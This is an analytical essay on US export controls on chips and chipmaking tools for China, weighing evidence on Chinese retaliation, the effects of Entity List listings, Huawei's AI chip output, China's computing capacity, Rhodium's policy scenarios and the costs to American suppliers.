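China's chip toolmakers have more orders than they can easily fill. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that component shortages could delay deliveries. Nine of the ten listed companies increased their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not improve (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Dozens of companies now make similar machines, and industry insiders expect many to merge or fail (Yicai Global, 2026, *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*).

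### Had the cost already been paid?

The usual argument for using export controls sparingly is that they push the target country to find other suppliers, which makes later controls less effective. Allen argues that by the time Biden took office, the United States and its allies already faced most of this disadvantage, because China was trying to replace their technology whatever they did. They would gain little by continuing to sell, so American policy had to change from dissuading China from pursuing self-reliance to making sure that the effort failed.

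Allen later added that half measures are the worst choice, because they have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. SMIC's listing in 2020 fits this description, since it alarmed Chinese chipmakers but still let them buy most of what they wanted.

Allen argues that sales would not have changed Beijing's mind, and compares them to an American offer of nuclear submarines, which China would buy and copy while still building its own. The comparison shows that a government may refuse to depend on a rival for something it considers vital. But submarines have no private buyers, whereas Chinese chipmakers could choose their suppliers and chose American machines before the sanctions.

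Solar cells are a closer comparison. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make them, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. The example shows that open trade doesn't reliably keep China dependent, though Allen does not claim that controls would have prevented China's dominance.

Allen also collected data on research spending by eight listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew extremely fast from 2015, before any of the modern controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the 2022 rule set off a boom. Allen suggests that subsidies had already reached the limit of what the industry could absorb, and that the rule slowed toolmakers by cutting them off from American parts and advice. But Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling foreign machines at the time, which may have temporarily reduced demand for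 local ones. Allen acknowledges that the data are inconclusive.

Other evidence suggests that new controls still had an effect. After October 2022, Beijing revived the Big Fund, which had been dormant because of waste and corruption, and put about $1.9 billion into YMTC; orders for Chinese equipment also jumped (CFO India (2023)). YMTC worked urgently with local suppliers to replace parts from Lam Research, an effort one person described to the South China Morning Post as a "life-or-death matter". Naura developed a substitute for the part that holds the wafer in Lam machines, which Lam could no longer service. One of Reuters' sources attributed Naura's rapid progress in etching to the 50 per cent requirement (*China Imposes 50% Local Sourcing Rule for Chipmakers*). CSET concluded that the controls had "almost certainly" helped increase demand for Chinese tools.

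Allen's argument is therefore convincing about what Beijing wanted but less so about how fast it could achieve it. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market has risen by at least half since 2023, so substitution still had plenty of room to speed up. The controls are only part of the reason for this rise. Chinese factories have also turned to local suppliers because of a worldwide shortage of tools, and Beijing chose to impose the 50 per cent requirement. Rising sales do not prove that a Chinese machine is as good as the foreign one it replaced.

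The drawbacks of a new control also depend on what it covers. In 2022 BIS allowed most older equipment to stay on sale, partly so that Chinese toolmakers would have to compete with better foreign machines for orders from ordinary factories. The proposal to ban all tools for 300 mm wafers would end that competition and give Naura and its rivals a protected market in which to improve. Washington can reasonably say that most of the drawbacks of restricting advanced tools have already occurred, but this is not true of ordinary tools.

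If Allen is right about Beijing's intentions, selling China the H20 and H200 will not change its plans, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports support his view. Even so, the supply of American chips can affect how quickly China carries them out. After Nvidia stopped shipping H200-class products in November 2026, a Chinese industry analyst predicted that a long halt would speed the move to domestic chips for running AI models (Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Tao wrote in the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in making the halt look harmless.

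### From Micron to Nvidia

Allen's calculation left out the harm China could do by retaliating. In April 2020 Xi had called for "countermeasures and deterrent capabilities based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", but when BIS issued the October 2022 rule, China had barely used such measures over chips. It responded to the rule by complaining to the World Trade Organization and began to hold up nearly all mergers involving American chip companies, many of which need Chinese approval.

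In March 2023 Beijing opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, and in May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the company's memory chips. Micron had about $3.3 billion in annual Chinese sales at stake. Choosing Micron limited the damage to China, because Samsung and SK Hynix could supply similar chips. CSIS suggested that the extra business for these two South Korean companies might also have encouraged South Korea to stay out of the American controls.

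Officials also pressed Chinese companies to buy local chips. Xi asked managers at a crane manufacturer whether all the chips in their crane were Chinese. The government urged carmakers to buy far more Chinese chips, which then made up only 5 per cent of the chips in Chinese cars.

Nvidia was harder to replace, and Beijing treated it less consistently. After Washington approved the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In September 2025 China's competition regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the conditions of a 2020 merger approval. The Congressional Research Service saw this partly as pressure on Nvidia to provide better chips, and reported that Beijing was also asking Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. But Beijing later kept out most of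 the much better H200s that Washington offered, so protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers must have been at least as important as getting better chips.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's strongest measures restrict its own exports. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its lithography rule, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips, radar and infrared optics. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted HBM and listed 140 organisations, China stopped nearly all sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. Observers widely took this as retaliation for the chip rules, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

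Rare earths gave Beijing far more leverage. These metals go into the magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and in 2024 China refined 91 per cent of the world's supply of the main ones, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began to require licences for seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs rather than to a chip control. The resulting shortage of magnets gave it something to trade for relief from chip controls. In July, Washington dropped its new licence requirement for chip-design software.

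In October 2025, less than two weeks after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, Beijing added five more rare earths to its controls and extended them to products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. The extension closely resembles the American rules on foreign-made chips. A magnet maker in Germany could need permission from Beijing to sell to a customer in a third country, much as TSMC needs permission from Washington to supply Huawei.

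Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month. In November China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. The American suspension weakened BIS's enforcement and is the clearest case of Chinese export controls changing an American one.

Most of the suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but Beijing extended them two months at a time while trade talks continued. The table draws on AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) and Global Rift.

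| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Five more rare earths, and foreign products containing Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
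| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military | December 2024 | In force |

The wider trade truce and the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule also run until 10 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, told Voice of America that China had extended the suspension of restrictions aimed at the United States but had kept its export control system. Exporters still need ordinary licences for these minerals, so Beijing can slow deliveries without announcing anything.

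This leverage has limits. On 16 November 2026, during the truce, BIS issued its rule on rented computing. China's commerce ministry objected the next day. A week later it still extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium and germanium, even though BIS had listed Megaspeed the day before. Beijing may have judged these measures less harmful than the much broader Affiliates Rule, or it may have cared more about tariffs. Either way, the threat of losing rare earths has made Washington more careful about some chip controls but has not stopped it from adding others.

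In 2023 Allen wrote that China might eventually restrict rare earths, but so far seemed to have decided that this would do more harm than good. Allen expected any cut-off to push other countries to open mines and refineries, which they already knew how to build. China imposed its restrictions two years later, and the investment Allen predicted has begun, but slowly. According to Global Rift, Bloomberg Intelligence expects output of the two main magnet metals outside China to more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030 but still fall 36 per cent short of demand.

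## What the controls achieved: the evidence

Beijing's bargaining for relief from the controls strongly suggests that they did some harm, but it is weak evidence of how much they achieved. Any assessment also depends on what one measures. A control can cut a company off from American suppliers without slowing China's chip industry, if another Chinese company takes over its work. Chinese chipmakers can fall behind while Chinese AI developers keep up by using smuggled or rented chips. Even a control that slows the company, the chip industry and AI developers may cost American companies more than it is worth.

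### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. SMIC was still refining its 7 nm process in 2026, about five years after it began shipping such chips. This suggests the controls succeeded if SMIC would otherwise have reached 5 nm, but that they failed if its customers would otherwise have gone to TSMC, leaving SMIC without the money to improve.

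Economists can get closer to an answer for single companies, because BIS lists some and not others. They measure how listed companies changed after their listing, then subtract how similar unlisted companies changed over the same years:

Effect = (listed after − listed before) − (unlisted after − unlisted before)

If a listed company's revenue falls from 100 million yuan to 80 million while the revenue of similar companies grows from 100 million to 120 million, the estimated effect is a loss of 40 million. This assumes that the listed company would have grown as much as the others, and the estimate is wrong if it wouldn't have. The method can't measure a country-wide control such as the one on AI chips, because there is no unaffected equivalent of China to compare with, so researchers have to rely on production estimates and models instead.

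### What happened to listed companies

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) applied this method to the Entity List. The three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. They started with 1,227 listed Chinese companies and found enough financial data for 149. They compared these with other companies in the same industries from 2012 to 2024, giving more weight to those that most resembled the listed ones.

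In the five years after BIS listed them, companies' revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets 36 per cent lower and employment 33 per cent lower. The revenue loss grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020. Profits and solvency did not clearly change. The paper concludes that a listing makes companies smaller but does not usually put them out of business.

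The large drop in sales is surprising because the restriction applies to what a company can buy. Albertson and colleagues suggest that worse components may make the company's products less attractive, that customers may avoid a listed company because they see it as risky, or that the company may be unable to fill its orders. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The conclusion about survival is the weakest part of the study because the sample includes only companies with at least three years of records after their listing, which excludes any that collapsed sooner. The revenue figures also don't show whether companies moved business to new affiliates. When Huawei sold Honor, for example, Huawei's revenue fell but the phones stayed on sale.

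*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines the same kind of listing from the suppliers' side. It combines three BIS lists with a database of companies' suppliers and customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York first published the paper as "Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling". American suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as BIS intended. They also ended 50 to 75 per cent more of their relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than similar American exporters did, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani, Han and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these customers would resell to listed companies or that BIS would list them next.

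The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue also rose at their existing suppliers in other countries, particularly US allies, which suggests that the listed companies bought more from them. This fits the House Select Committee's finding that toolmakers outside the United States gained sales as American rules tightened. But the number of suppliers doesn't measure the quality of what they supply. It stays the same when a factory replaces an American etching machine with a worse Chinese one.

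The New York study also reveals a problem with MITRE's estimates. If American companies avoid unlisted Chinese customers too, the controls also hurt the unlisted companies in the comparison, and the true effect of a listing is larger than estimated. However, some unlisted companies probably took over business that listed rivals lost, which would make the estimates too large, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

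### Huawei's output of AI chips

Losing American suppliers may also push companies to do more research. Albertson and colleagues cite a study of a 2007 rule that restricted some exports to China for military uses. Affected Chinese companies raised their research spending by roughly half and obtained more patents. For AI chips, a better measure is how much computing power Chinese companies can produce, because spending and patents measure effort.

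*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that Nvidia's output of computing power this year is about 25 times Huawei's. This does not support a Huawei executive's claim in 2025, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Huawei and other Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs on computing power.

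Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because the chips differ in strength, Epoch also converts each total into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the company would produce 6 per cent as much as Nvidia. Huawei's strongest chip does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

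High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than anything else. The next table shows Epoch's estimate of where the memory for this year's chips comes from.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made, in place of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
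| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese-made HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before BIS restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. The restriction would therefore take about two years to have its full effect.

If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output would stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it could also smuggle in ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Chinese memory production should grow quickly after 2028. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

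As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of each chip will matter more. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC can't easily close that gap.

The effect of the controls is unusually clear in Huawei's case, because in 2018 it was one of the first two companies to sell phones with TSMC's 7 nm processors. Without the 2020 rule on foreign factories, it could presumably have kept ordering TSMC's best chips and fitted them with Korean memory. Its AI chips would be much better, but it might sell fewer of them, since Chinese customers would also be free to buy from Nvidia. The harm to SMIC is harder to judge, because it was well behind TSMC before the controls began and has gained Huawei as a customer as a result of them.

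### How much computing China has

The difference is visible in satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used such images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's past sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings, allowing four months between sale and use.

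Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

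Even this site probably depended heavily on a failure of the controls, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. One site is also a poor measure of the whole country, because China may spread its chips over more sites and its AI developers use many American chips.

*No Red Flags* (2026), by Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly a million H100s. The estimate relies partly on private sources, but public trade figures are consistent with it. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it first ships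 them.

Much of that difference could be ordinary servers, which companies can legally send to China through other countries. Prices are better evidence that AI chips reached China. Servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts this rented computing at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026. The article forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it appeared three weeks before BIS restricted such rentals.

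| Source of computing | Approximate size in H100s | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own chips | 880,000 | Production in 2026 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 1 million | All that have arrived and are still there |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | Capacity in 2026 |
| H200s bought under licence | Under 100,000 | Purchases up to late October 2026 |

These figures can't be added together, because some count one year's production and others count all the chips in use. But they show that chips that escaped the controls, or that the controls did not yet cover, have been at least as important to Chinese AI as Huawei's. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes this year.

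Estimates of the total gap between American and Chinese computing capacity are lower than Epoch's figure for Huawei and Nvidia because they count American chips in China's total. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American capacity at about seven times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of nine to one. These ratios are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers, because the American government can't otherwise know how Chinese companies use it. Converting chips into H100 equivalents also leaves out memory, networks and software, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

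### Rhodium's two scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026, estimates how different American policies would change the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a "transactional" approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. Rhodium runs each scenario twice, once assuming that Chinese chip production grows slowly and once assuming that it grows fast.

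| American lead in computing | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese growth | 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium projects that strict enforcement would double the lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12. Under that policy, China's own production would be the biggest factor by 2030, when the lead would be 17 times or 5 depending on how much China makes. If Rhodium is right, controls on chip exports will matter most in the next year or two, and controls on chipmaking tools and memory will matter more after that.

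The strict scenario optimistically assumes that officials can stop smuggling and police rented computing, both of which they have so far done badly. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers will keep the government from committing to either.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

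Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than these ratios might suggest. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls combine with a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

A simple calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose developers use four times as much computing each year to train their largest models. If computing were all that mattered, a country with a seventh as much would be about 17 months behind:

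log 7 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years

Distillation explains part of the difference, because a developer can learn from a finished American model without repeating all the work that went into it. Catching up also takes less work because researchers publish many of their methods, and a developer who knows that an approach works can skip the experiments that failed. Chinese engineers have also had a strong reason to use their chips efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s, which have slower links between chips.

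Comparing national totals may also be misleading. American companies use much of their computing to serve customers, while a Chinese company can put a large share of its chips into one training run. A chip shortage will then affect the quality of China's best model less than it affects how many people can use the model or how many experiments its developers can run at once. Parrack expects the shortage to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more computing will be able to run more AI systems as researchers and workers.

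There is some direct evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

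The small gap between models therefore doesn't show that the controls failed, since Chinese models might have caught up without them. A wider gap in 2027 wouldn't prove that the controls worked, either. Parekh, a technology commentator, points out that the American government and AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which of the three measures caused it.

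### What the controls cost American companies

Crosignani and colleagues also measured what suppliers lost when BIS listed their customers. They studied 250 such events from 2010 to 2022, affecting 156 American suppliers, and used each supplier's earlier share price movements to predict how its shares would have moved without the listing. Within 20 trading days, the shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent relative to the prediction. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion.

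Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent compared with similar American companies that exported to China. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks lent them less and charged them more. The suppliers did not find enough new customers, at home or in allied countries, to replace the Chinese ones. Their investment did not clearly fall, which somewhat eases the worry that controls weaken the companies they are meant to protect.

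In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds that owned shares in the affected suppliers also had lower and more volatile returns.

The $130 billion is a one-off fall in market value, spread over 12 years, not an annual loss of income. It also reflects investors' fears about the future, which may have been worse than what happened. The share data end in 2022, so they mostly measure the effect of controls on named Chinese customers, not of the later country-wide controls on AI chips.

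Nvidia's experience suggests that lost sales in China cost a chip seller less than they seem to, at least during a boom. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China, and its overall H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Yet its revenue from data-centre computing was $33.8 billion, 50 per cent more than a year before. When buyers elsewhere are waiting for chips, a manufacturer can sell them what it would have sent to China. Toolmakers are more exposed, because the five largest got 39 per cent of their revenue from China in 2024.

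### Which tools worked, and for how long

| Tool | How fast it worked | How long it lasted | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial order on ZTE, 2018 | Within weeks | Three months | Trump lifted it at Xi's request |
| Entity List entry for Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Within days | Still in force | Other Chinese memory makers grew |
| Refusal of Dutch licences for EUV machines, 2019 | At once | Still in force | Chinese factories used older DUV machines |
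| Foreign direct product rule for Huawei, 2020 | Within a year or so, as stocks ran down | Still in force, but weaker since 2023 | SMIC's progress, and orders to TSMC through other companies |
| Entity List entry for SMIC, 2020 | Hardly at all | BIS rewrote it in 2024 | It allowed almost every tool |
| Performance limits on AI chips, 2022 | Slowly | Still in force, with H200s eligible for licences | Redesigned chips, smuggling and rented computing |
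| Restriction on HBM, 2024 | About two years | Still in force | Stockpiles and smuggling |

How quickly the controls took effect depended mostly on what the target already had. ZTE needed a steady supply of chips for every phone it made, and Jinhua's engineers left before its factory was ready. Huawei and the buyers of HBM had time to build up stocks. The legal form of the controls mattered less. BIS put both Jinhua and SMIC on the Entity List, with opposite results, because it wrote the licensing terms differently and SMIC was already an established manufacturer.

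The most durable control is on EUV machines, which are much easier to keep track of than AI chips.

An effective control does not necessarily have political support. The order against ZTE was probably the most effective measure in the table while it was in force, but it lasted the shortest time.

### The case for tighter controls

McGuire and the House Select Committee want controls that cover all of China and whole classes of equipment, because narrower controls let SMIC and others keep buying. Rhodium's figures give the argument some support, since strict enforcement would greatly widen the American lead by 2027.

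The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a related case against selling the H200, arguing that three million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch's estimates are consistent with that claim, but not with the article's claim that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 production would be nearly four times Nvidia's.

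The argument for urgency depends on a forecast about AI. Rhodium reports that Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon. If the first country to reach that point gains a lasting lead, delaying China by two or three years could be decisive, even if China later makes all its own chips. The delay would also let American companies slow down for safety without being overtaken.

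Critics can reply that tighter rules would increase the drawbacks as well as the benefits. Beijing used rare earths to win the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and could do so again. A ban on ordinary tools would hurt toolmakers far more than the chip controls have hurt Nvidia. Supporters can answer, as Allen does, that half measures already have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones.

### The case for doubt

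Chinese toolmakers' rising sales and the research on the 2007 rule both fit CSIS's warning that controls become less effective as China develops its own technology. The New York study adds that the controls depend on the technological lead of the same companies they harm financially.

According to Rhodium, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Huang also plays down the idea that AI that builds its successors would be a turning point. If AI improves gradually, there is no decisive date by which China must catch up, and the long-term growth of its chip industry matters more than its shortage of chips in 2027.

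Epoch's work on software supports part of this. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI developers use it, find its faults and report them. When export controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, Huawei gets the same kind of help. Epoch thinks this process has barely started, and that Huawei's software is still years behind. But it is still a drawback of the controls, and it grows the longer Chinese developers go without Nvidia's chips.

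Nvidia's argument about dependence is weak because it requires China to accept the chips, and Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved. Nvidia also has a large commercial interest in the debate. CSIS's warning is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how long the controls can work, and Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind in per-chip performance until at least 2030. Whether a delay of that length justifies the drawbacks of the controls depends largely on how much AI changes in the meantime, which we can't determine from the history of export controls.
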